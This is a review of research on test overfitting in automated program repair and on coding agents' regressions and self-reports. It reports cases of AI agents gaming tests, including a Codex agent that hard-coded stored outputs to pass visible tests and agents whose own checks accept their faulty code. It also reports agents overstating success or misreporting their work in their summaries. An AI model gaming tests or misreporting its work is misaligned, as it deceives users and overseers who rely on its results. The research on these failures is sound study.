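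Even though the tests checked the output properly, almost all of the 110 plausible patches amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it stop early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature removed the failure. One bug in libtiff came from a faulty check for oversized numbers. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

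Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three. GenProg, which can also add code, found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two. Because Kali did at least as well without adding anything, passing these tests is poor evidence that a bug has been repaired.

Stronger tests rejected GenProg's wrong patches but could not help it find correct ones that it was unable to generate. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced no patches.

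Qi and colleagues also point out that a suite may be good enough for human developers but not for an automatic tool. Suppose a suite catches 99% of wrong patches, and only one in 1,000 of a tool's candidates is correct. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 10 wrong ones and one correct one will pass, so about 91% of the patches that pass are wrong. If a programmer whose changes are correct 80% of the time submits 1,000 changes to the same suite, 800 correct ones and about two wrong ones will pass. The chance that a passing change is correct therefore depends on how the change was produced as well as on the tests.

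### Repairs that left programs worse

Measuring overfitting requires tests that the repair tool has not used. The same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for six assignments in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other mostly automatically, using a tool that looks for inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution. They could then give a repair tool one suite and grade its patches on the other.

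With the instructor's tests, GenProg found a plausible patch for 60% of the programs it tried to repair. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. Some of the failures predated the repair, so Smith and colleagues also compared each program's results before and after it.

In these experiments, repair often did more harm than good to programs that had worked fairly well. The more tests a program passed at the start, the more likely TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) was to break behaviour that the held-out tests checked. GenProg showed a slight opposite trend, but its patches still broke more than they fixed in programs that initially passed less than 75% of the tests, and improved the other programs only a little.

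One of the assignments was to return the middle of three numbers. A student's program gave no answer when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest, but passed all the other tests. Working from the automatically generated suite, GenProg produced a patch with a simple effect: whenever the second number is smaller than the first, return the third. Only one of the six generated tests has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number happens to be the right answer. The instructor's suite had three such tests with different numbers:

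| Input | Correct answer | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | **8** |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | **2** |

The patch fixed one case and broke two. On the instructor's suite, the program went from passing six of seven tests to passing five.

The tool generally produced better patches when it had more of the instructor's tests. Patches made with the generated suite did much worse on held-out tests than patches made with the instructor's, even though the generated tests covered every branch of the model solution. A test can run an incorrect line of code and still pass.

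The students' own fixes also overfitted, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the tools' patches. The students were beginners, though, and could see how many tests they had passed but not the tests themselves. The programs were also tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the rates may not apply to large projects.

### Deriving a patch from the tests

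Other repair tools work out what a fix must do before constructing it. Angelix picks out an expression that is probably faulty, works out what values it would need for the tests to pass, and constructs a new expression that produces those values.

This is less haphazard than GenProg's method, but the tests still may not contain enough information. If an expression must equal 1 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, both *y* − *x* and plain *x* will pass. They give different answers when *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, but a suite that doesn't test that case provides no basis for choosing between them. Angelix chooses the expression closest to the original code, which is a sensible guess that may be wrong.

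*Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) tested Angelix and several related methods on the student programs and on programming contest entries, again using separate suites for repair and grading. These tools also overfitted. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) reports that 73 to 81% of the patches in the 2018 study were overfitting. Le and colleagues suggest that the tools may overfit partly because they return the first solution they find.

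### Incomplete fixes and new regressions

In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) distinguish two ways a patch can overfit, both of which can occur in the same patch. The fix is incomplete if the program still gives wrong results for some of the inputs it handled wrongly before, and the patch introduces a regression if the program now gives wrong results for inputs it used to handle correctly.

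Deleting the export tool's name check introduces a regression, because the tool used to reject empty names and now accepts them. A patch that made a special exception for the name "O" would pass the same tests, but the fix would be incomplete because the tool would still reject a customer called "Q". Cuadron and Gupta draw a similar distinction between a regression and a silent miss in their work on coding agents.

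Yu and colleagues asked whether automatically generated tests could prevent either problem. A generator can easily produce inputs, but it also needs the correct output for each one, which is known as the oracle problem. EvoSuite, the generator they used, runs the existing program and records its behaviour as the expected result. This gives valid tests of behaviour to preserve when the program already handles the inputs correctly, but tests for inputs affected by the bug will require the wrong output.

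Their method, UnsatGuided, tries to remove these bad tests by discarding any generated test that conflicts with what the human-written tests require of the repair. They evaluated it on 224 bugs from real Java programs in the Defects4J collection. The generated tests reduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but did little for incomplete fixes. Tests based on a program's recorded behavior can reveal that a patch has changed something, but not how the program should behave where it was already wrong.

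A coding agent could catch some broken requirements by recording the program's outputs on many inputs before an edit and comparing them with the outputs afterwards. This would work even if nobody remembered why each behaviour was there. For example, if an edit made an export tool stop rejecting records with an empty name, the comparison would reveal the change as long as the inputs included such a record.

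However, the comparison would also flag every change the user had asked for, and someone would have to separate those from the regressions. It would treat earlier mistakes as correct behaviour, so an agent that had silently missed a requirement would end up with a test that passes only if the mistake remains. It also might not have prevented the cleo regression, where GPT-5.6 saw the old behaviour and wrongly decided that nobody needed it.

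### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

An auditor who already has a correct fix can largely avoid the oracle problem by generating tests from the fixed program. Ye and colleagues generated about 4.5 million tests from developers' own fixes to check 638 patches from 14 repair tools, and counted a patch as overfitting if it failed any of them.

The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches (72%) that researchers had judged to be overfitting. They also exposed errors in ten patches that the researchers who built the tools had labelled correct. Of the 257 patches with that label, the tests wrongly rejected only six, three of them because of an optimization or imperfection in the developers' fix.

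Judging patches by eye was not always reliable. Three tools produced an identical patch for one bug, but their developers variously called it correct, overfitting and unknown. A panel of outside programmers called it overfitting. After further discussion, the researchers who had disagreed or been unsure accepted that it was correct.

Of the 110 patches from GenProg, an older program repair tool, that passed their test suites, 105 (about 95%) were wrong. In *SWE-Proof*, 26.8% of coding agents' passing patches failed extra tests. Agents therefore seem much better than the older tools, although the bugs and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

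Another approach is to train a model to recognise overfitting patches. Zhang and colleagues' ComPass predicts whether a patch is correct from the code before and after the change, without running it. It was right for 88% of 2,274 plausible patches from more than 30 repair tools. Its predictions could help reviewers decide which patches to inspect first, but some will be wrong.

### What agents have that repair tools lacked

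Coding agents share GenProg's basic problem, since their tests also cover only part of what a program should do. Unlike GenProg, they can read the requirements in ordinary language, so they have a reason to keep a name check even if no test covers it, and they can write new tests for behaviour that the existing suite leaves out.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) examined how much written requirements help an agent that also has tests to aim for. Each of its 30 tasks comes with a specification, some starter code and a visible test suite. The tasks range from a program that reads JSON files (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

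The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover selecting rows, joining two tables and grouping results, and a held-out test might require all three in one query. The specification covers these combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

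Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but did much worse on the held-out ones. For Claude Code, the average gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000 lines.

The most extreme failures resemble GenProg's. A Codex agent asked to build a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected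 the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but did not share the information they needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from joined tables. This looks more like incomplete work than cheating, so "reward hacking gap" is a misleading name for much of what the benchmark measures. A small gap is not necessarily a good sign, since a compiler that does not work at all can have a gap of zero.

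Showing agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. As with GenProg, better tests helped only if the agent could do what the tests required.

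Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. Its development relied on a collection of more than 900 test programs for checking professional compilers, and the compiler passed all of them. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled most valid programs correctly but also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that calls a function with too many arguments. The original collection contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler would reject invalid ones.

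The name check missing from the export tool and the safety check deleted from libtiff would both have rejected bad input. Such checks have no visible effect when the input is good, so a test suite made up of ordinary examples can pass without them. This may make them particularly easy to lose during later edits. SpecBench does not measure how often that happens, because its agents build programs from starter code and do not receive a series of requests.

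### Tests that agents write themselves

If the suite doesn't test one of the user's requirements, an agent could write a test for it from the requirement itself. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this on 291 requirements from 13 Python projects. The agent receives one requirement, the project's code and an implementation of the requirement. It then writes test inputs, along with checks that any correct result should pass.

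The researchers run the agent's checks on several versions of the code. One is correct, one violates the requirement, and at least one differs from the correct version only in ways the requirement allows. They call the checks faithful if the violating version fails and all the others pass.

A language model created the violations, and a model from another company confirmed them. Zhong and colleagues kept a violation only if it passed the tests that came with the feature, so every one is a broken requirement that those tests missed. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the tasks, and their judgement matched the models' decisions 98% of the time.

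| Agent | Caught the violation | Rejected a correct version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

The agents' tests caught 65 to 82% of the violations that the existing tests had missed, so they can add a lot of protection. But they also rejected correct code in 15 to 27% of tasks, usually because they checked for an implementation detail that the requirement did not mention. An agent might change working code to pass such a test, or learn to distrust its tests and ignore a real failure.

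In these experiments, the agents wrote their checks while looking at correct code, whereas an agent that writes tests after a faulty edit is looking at its own mistake. Zhong and colleagues simulated this on 100 of the tasks by showing agents the version that violated the requirement, while still instructing them to treat the requirement, not the code, as the standard.

| Agent | Caught the violation: shown correct code | Caught the violation: shown faulty code | Faithful: shown correct code | Faithful: shown faulty code |
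|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | 44% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 33% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 67% | 52% | 28% |

When their own checks rejected the code they were checking, Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3 usually treated the checks as wrong, and their final checks often accepted the faulty code. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually treated the code as wrong. They still caught most violations, but their checks also rejected the correct version much more often than before.

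This helps explain why passing an agent's own tests was such weak evidence of success in BOBA-Bench. Tests that an agent writes after an edit may check for whatever its code already does, including its mistakes. It is probably better to write a test for each requirement as soon as it works and keep that test in the project. In the export example, that would have meant writing a test for empty names after the second request, before the third edit deleted the check.

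The exact rates are specific to this benchmark. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch than violations selected because existing tests missed them. But a check that seems faithful here might still reject a correct version that the researchers did not try. Agents also received one requirement at a time, whereas an agent in a long session has to remember every active requirement to test them all.

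### Testing the wrong part of the program

A test can also have the right input and expected result but run the wrong code. Feng and colleagues examined the agents' actions in every run that FeatureLoop graded as a failure. In 75.3% of these runs (about 198 of 263), the agent either never checked the feature the way a user would reach it or checked a substitute, such as an internal function or a stub (a simplified stand-in for part of the program). The agent that tested its merging function but not the live service is one example.

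In the export tool, an agent could move the name check into its own function and test that the function rejects an empty name. That test would still pass if a later edit stopped the exporter from calling the function. A test that runs the whole export with an empty name and expects a rejection would fail.

This sort of mistake is hard to avoid when several parts of a program have to stay consistent. On the tasks that none of the 12 models completed, Feng and colleagues attribute 32.4% of failures mainly to components that held inconsistent information, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models solved. For example, a parser and a display component can each pass their own tests while storing different versions of the same document.

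Feng and colleagues inspected only failed runs, and 75.3% of these lacked a realistic test. This does not establish that a realistic test would have prevented the failures. There is no matching figure for successful runs, and if successful agents skip the same checks almost as often, missing tests would explain less of the failure rate than 75.3% implies.

### What a regression suite can certify

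When a regression test passes both before and after an edit, it shows that the program still gives an acceptable result for that input, under the conditions of the test. How much of a requirement this protects depends on which faults would make the test fail. In the export tool, suppose each of the following tests passes:

| Test | A fault it would catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary record exports without an error | The exporter crashes | The date format is wrong |
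| The name-checking function rejects an empty name | The function accepts empty names | The exporter no longer calls the function |
| CSV export rejects an empty name | CSV export has lost the check | JSON export never had the check |
| CSV and JSON export both reject an empty name | Either format has lost the check | A name made only of spaces gets through |

A team can find out whether its test suite protects a requirement by deliberately breaking that requirement. If someone deletes the check for empty names and every test still passes, the suite does not protect that requirement. Zhong and colleagues selected their 291 violations in essentially this way. Their work shows that the tests of real projects have such gaps, but not how common the gaps are.

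A high pass rate is weak evidence about behaviour the suite does not test, because the tests are not a random sample of everything the software should do. If a team picked 300 checks at random from that full set and all of them passed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all such checks would fail, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A regression suite does not support that estimate, because people write tests for the behaviour they have thought of. An agent that can see the tests also keeps editing until they pass, so any regressions left are ones the suite cannot detect.

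A failing test does not prove that the agent has broken a requirement, because the test may be out of date, like the two that misled Claude Fable 5 in the lkml case. An agent can truthfully report that all tests pass, but the user also needs to know which active requirements those tests cover.

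## Whether later work repairs the damage

When agents in BOBA-Bench worked without feedback, their later work seldom fixed failures that had gotten past the tests. Cuadron and Gupta followed 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain because of a regression or a silent miss. Depending on the model, 14 to 33% of them ever passed again, mostly within one or two requests. The other failures remained as agents kept building on the code.

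### The same task from two starting points

To measure the consequences of this, Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain, a benchmark published in October 2026. It contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode is a sequence of three real changes, such as bug fixes or new features. Most changes are small, with a median developer patch of 17 lines in one file.

An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier tasks and once from its own. Both attempts use the same instructions, model and hidden tests. Each task begins in a new conversation, so only the code carries over from the agent's earlier work.

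Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents' completion rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). When the tests of all earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. All ten combinations of system and model did worse on both measures when starting from their own code.

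Random variation between runs probably didn't cause the gap in new-task success. At the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The gap also grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, when the code contained two of the agent's earlier changes instead of one. The damage seems to accumulate, although three tasks are too few to show how far.

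### Failures that agents inherit

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed an earlier test before the new task began.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Every test passes, from developers' code | Every test passes, from agent's code | Difference in new-task success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 |
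| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 |

Only 1.9% of the attempts with an inherited failure, about 25 of 1,349, ended with every test passing. The measure partly explains this low rate, because passing every test required the agent to repair an old failure that nobody had told it about. But agents also did worse when judged on the new task alone, so the old failures interfered with later work.

The disadvantage disappeared where the agents' code had passed every earlier test. Pan and colleagues then removed the tasks that earlier changes had already completed and some they could not evaluate. With those removed, the agents' own code scored 2.7 points higher (95% interval −0.5 to 6.1), so they conclude that any disadvantage is at most half a point. That limit applies only to passing every test. For the new task alone, the interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so a small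 penalty is still possible.

Most of the inherited failures are probably not regressions. Agents passed the first task's tests only about 43% of the time, so more than half of the second tasks started from code that had never met the first request. SWE-Maintain is therefore better evidence that requirements agents silently missed stay unmet than that agents break working behaviour.

Test design explains some of the failures. In 26% of the cases with an inherited failure, the tests found missing names or mismatched function signatures, which may reflect choices that only the developers made. But agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

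In one episode, an agent working on unidiff, a library that reads descriptions of code changes, copied its own mistake. Its first task was to add a function that accepts text, but it lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let one of the library's main classes accept text as well. The agent completed this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty line-splitting and failed again. It had received no feedback that the first version was wrong, which fits the verification explanation.

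### A change that passed its tests and failed later

The parse_crontab case is an exception to the main finding because the agent's code passed every earlier test and still caused a failure. The parse_crontab library interprets schedules for cron, a program that runs jobs at set times. The agent's first task was to make the library work under Python 3, which had dropped the xrange function.

The developers defined xrange once for the whole file, along with a list of the number types the library accepts. The agent replaced the old names only inside the function the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first and second tasks.

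Later changes from the project's history added code elsewhere that used xrange and the list of number types. Only the developers' version defined these two names. The third task was to accept "sun", for Sunday, as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent completed it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, 8 of the 10 tests stopped at an undefined name in code unrelated to Sunday.

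Pan and colleagues say the agent's first change fixed only the symptoms. This seems fair, since the task was to make the library work under Python 3, not just one function. But the code that failed came from developers who could rely on their own definitions. Anyone adding it to the agent's version in a real project would probably have seen the error the first time they ran it. The case therefore supports the measurement explanation at least as much as the verification explanation.

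### Agent code that passes the same tests

Patel and colleagues explain the damage differently. In CodeThread, their experiment with restored functions, agent-written code carried an average penalty of about 5.5 points even though it passed the same tests as the human original. That average covers the 406 tasks that all four models could attempt. The penalty was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (restructuring existing code).

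They attribute part of the damage to untested differences in input checking and error handling, such as returning an empty value where the original raised an error. Among tasks solved with only one of the two versions, the odds that it was the human version were 1.8 times as high when the versions differed in this way. But the statistical model explained little of the variation, and an AI judge linked such a difference to the failing test in only 20.6% of the cases it examined.

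The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. CodeThread's 4-point penalty for bug fixes is just outside the range that SWE-Maintain allows for new-task success. CodeThread also includes larger changes across several files, where one model had the biggest loss. Both results are compatible with the verification explanation. In SWE-Maintain, agents leave failures that only hidden tests reveal, and in CodeThread they leave differences that no test reveals until a later task depends on them.

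The choice of agent may matter as much as whether an agent or a person wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people working on the same projects, and follows the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of code quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than they did from people.

### Telling an agent that something is wrong

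Agents repair much more when told that their work has failed. In the BOBA-Bench runs with one "verification failed" message and one repair, Cuadron and Gupta sent the message in a new conversation, along with the failed request's specification.

Across ten models, the share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request rose from 8–30% to 28–60%.

| Model | Repaired without the message | Repaired with the message | Change in chains completed (points) | Change in chains with a regression (points) |
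|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30% | 60% | +7.1 | +4.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 16% | 49% | +22.1 | +3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 39% | +2.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 31% | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 8% | 28% | +7.1 | +3.6 |

The message may not account for the whole improvement, because the agent was also given the specification again and had a turn devoted to repairs. But in a related experiment, starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message did not help.

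Repairing a mistake also seems to make later failures less likely. In earlier runs that kept one conversation open, agents failed the next request 3 to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23 to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of this difference may arise because the repaired mistakes were in easier parts of the project.

In the single-conversation runs, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after one bare message and about 46% when the message named the failing tests. They needed about three rounds of the bare message to repair as many, and more than 40% of the misses remained even after eight rounds.

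In new conversations, naming the failing tests raised the repair rate from 17% to 45% for Opus 5.5 and from 13% to 37% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These rates are lower than those in the table partly because they count whole requests, including ones where an older failure remained. But agents also broke a working test in 12 to 13% of rounds that named a test, compared with 5 to 7% of rounds with a bare message. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the larger changes agents made when they knew which tests were failing.

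These results mostly support the verification explanation. If low effort were the cause, repeating the demand should have worked about as well as naming the test. But an agent can infer from a test's name a requirement that the specification left out, so unclear specifications may account for part of the gain.

### When a report describes the problem

FeatureLoop's failure reports give agents more help than a bare message, but Feng and colleagues found that only 113 of 733 failed stages (15.4%) recovered within the two attempts allowed, 95 on the first and 18 on the second.

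The rate is low partly because a stage counts as recovered only if every requirement so far works. As in BOBA-Bench, one unrepaired mistake can therefore count against every later stage. The recovery rate also depends heavily on the programming language. In TypeScript tasks, only 14 of the 354 failed stages (4%) recovered, compared with 26% in the other tasks.

Agents also struggled to repair individual requirements. Of 455 later requirements that failed at first, they repaired 91 within two attempts, and 19 of those repairs left some other requirement unmet. A successful repair could be simple. In 1Panel, a tool for managing servers, Qwen 3.8 Flash wrote a feature that worked only after the full server had started. After one report of the problem, it moved the check into the feature, and the repair lasted to the end of the task.

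The reports may explain less of FeatureLoop's higher completion rate than the overall comparison suggests. In 119 cases, a model completed a task in the version with reports but failed it in the version without them. In 57 of those cases, the agent received no reports during its successful run, so the difference must have come from something else, such as chance.

The verification explanation accounts for only some of these results, because the agents had received descriptions of at least some of the problems. Feng and colleagues found that the agent had carried a known problem forward in 140 of the 263 failed runs. An agent might do this because it was trained to appear finished, or because it tried to fix the problem and failed. The benchmark also moves the agent on to the next request after two failed repairs.

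### Fixing code that already works

Asking a model to repair code that is already correct can damage it. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested two small models on 800 short C++ programs from programming contests, some correct and some not. The models had to look for a bug, fix anything they found, and repeat the process on the result. They had no tests, no description of what the program should do, and no record of their earlier changes.

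The table shows how often each round broke a correct program or repaired an incorrect one, in runs that began with a correct program. The models either edited one passage at a time or rewrote the whole file.

| Model and method | Broke a correct program | Repaired an incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit | 29.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 4.0% |
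| Qwen2.5-7B, one edit | 42.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 9.9% | 1.6% |

If the rates in the first row stayed constant, repeated rounds would eventually leave about 17% of programs correct, since 6.2 / (6.2 + 29.3) is about 0.17. Real runs did not follow this formula exactly, because many settled on a version that no longer changed. Others returned to earlier versions. In one run, Gemini changed a length calculation from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k* and then back, giving a reason each time.

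Wang-Lin and colleagues also stopped Qwen from editing by suppressing a pattern in its internal activity that they associate with buggy code. This preserved every correct program but fixed none of the incorrect ones. The pattern apparently controlled whether Qwen edited, but it did not reliably distinguish buggy code from correct code.

These models are much weaker than current coding agents, and even a skilled programmer would struggle to correct a program without knowing its purpose. Current models break correct code far less often. Cuadron and Gupta falsely told GPT-5.6 that correct work had failed, and it broke the work 1.4% of the time when the same conversation continued. In new conversations, the models with finished results broke correct work in about 4 to 11% of cases.

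Even a low damage rate matters if most of the code is correct. Suppose a team asks for repairs after each of 100 submissions, 6 of which are wrong. GPT-5.6 repaired about 29% of its real failures in the experiment with false alarms. At that rate, it would fix about 1.7 of the wrong submissions, but it would also break about 1.3 of the 94 correct ones. If it broke 4% of the correct submissions, it would have to repair nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones to fix as many as it broke. It is therefore much better to ask for repairs only when there is evidence of a failure.

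*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) studies repairs to formal specifications, which are precise descriptions written in logic or a planning language. The repair process broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct when a language model diagnosed the errors, compared with 1.3% when the diagnosis was based on fixed rules. These specifications are not ordinary programs, but the result again suggests that repairs depend on reliable information about what is wrong.

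### Keeping a record of the project

Instead of waiting for a failure, an agent could keep notes on what it must preserve. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, describe a system that adds such notes to Claude Code. The agent keeps four records:

- its current problem and working theory
- a log of findings, edits, test results and decisions
- connections between parts of the project
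- approaches that have repeatedly failed

The system condenses these records into a short brief that the agent can consult. Before certain risky edits, such as changing how other code calls a function or deleting a file, it searches for callers, tests and documentation that the edit might affect. The agent notes what it has checked and what still needs attention. Before finishing, it has to return to the original request and deal with anything unresolved. If the agent seems stuck, for example because it keeps rereading the same file, a separate session can search the full log for anything the agent has missed.

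Zou and colleagues tested the system with Claude Sonnet 5 on a series of refactoring tasks. With the system, 95.4% of checks on related imports, function calls and documentation passed, up from 87.0%. The share of task chains completed in full rose from 29.4% to 35.3%. If there were 17 chains, as these percentages suggest, the increase was one chain.

The StateHarness evaluation also used 37 chains from ChainSWE, a benchmark of related bugs in the same project. It compared StateHarness with unmodified Claude Code and with LongHorizon-Harness, which divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor.

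| System | Bugs fixed | Regressions | Leftover inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 60 |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 69 |
| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 43 |

StateHarness fixed more bugs and left fewer inconsistencies than Claude Code alone, but it also caused more regressions (23 versus 16). The counts are small and come from one model, so the difference may be partly chance. Even so, the result is poor support for the idea that better notes are enough to preserve working behaviour. The notes can remind an agent to check a related file, but they don't show whether the file still works.

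The refactoring results somewhat support the verification explanation, since the agent missed fewer consequences of its edits when the system pointed to places that might need attention. A note left at request 8 might also have prevented the cleo regression. The ChainSWE experiment does not test whether notes can carry a requirement into a new conversation, because the agent received all the bugs in a single request and worked on them in one continuous run.

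## How accurately agents report their work

An agent that breaks a requirement does less harm if it reports the break, because the user can then ask for a repair. In a sample of agents' reports from real coding sessions, more than a third contained at least one false or unsupported claim. There is much less evidence on whether agents disclose regressions.

### A random sample of reports

Yang and colleagues studied agents' reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who work on public projects and chose to publish their session logs. The researchers randomly selected 500 sessions, took one complete report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 reports that described work the agent had done. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels.

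A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

The reports contained almost six checkable claims on average, and most of the claims were faithful, so the 37% figure does not mean that 37% of what agents report is false. Some of the errors were also minor. For example, one agent reported that a list used infinite scrolling when users had to click a "Load more" button.

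The 37.24% figure may be too low, because Yang and colleagues did not count a doubtful claim against a report if they could not settle it from the records. Sessions that developers abandoned may also have left no logs, so the sample may miss some of the worst failures. But developers who publish their logs are early adopters, and their agents may behave differently from those in private company projects. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all agent work.

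### What users complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines problems that users noticed in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Some of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so the evidence overlaps with that of Yang and colleagues. A language model searched each session for "misalignment", meaning breakdowns that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

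The agent had misreported the state of its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640. In one, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes. One session can contain several episodes, and many contain none. Even if each of the 3,640 episodes came from a different session, they would cover only 18% of sessions. That is well below 37%, but Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if a user objected to it, whereas Yang and colleagues searched the random sample for errors whether or not anyone had noticed them.

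Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent per user message, while inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of misalignment episodes. False reports may therefore have become rarer too, but more slowly than other problems. Command-line sessions also became more common later in the period, and inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line tools, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within each type of tool, the increase in its share was not statistically significant.

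### Errors that agents admitted

To study what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues started from a separate set of 1,221 annotations, in which Tang and colleagues had marked inaccurate self-reporting by agents. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. They classified 339 of these and excluded the other 56 because the records did not show clearly enough what had happened.

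| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised complete results, but the page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, but it does |
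| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy in production, but the health check had tested an older one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

In one case of overstated success, a user reported that a program kept failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and said this ensured the tables would exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent examined the routine and found that it discarded every piece of database code it received, because each piece began with a comment.

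The agent made the edit and described it correctly, but treated it as proof of a result it had not checked. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims of this type. In another 110 claims, agents said that work was complete when part of it was missing, and in 71 they promised behaviour that failed under some condition the promise covered.

These proportions apply only to errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users find out quickly when a feature doesn't work, but they may never discover that a technical explanation was wrong. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the errors counted here. For the same reason, multiplying 69.3% by the 37.24% from the random sample would not correctly estimate how many reports overstate success.

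### What a false report costs the user

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the false report in 286 of the admitted cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

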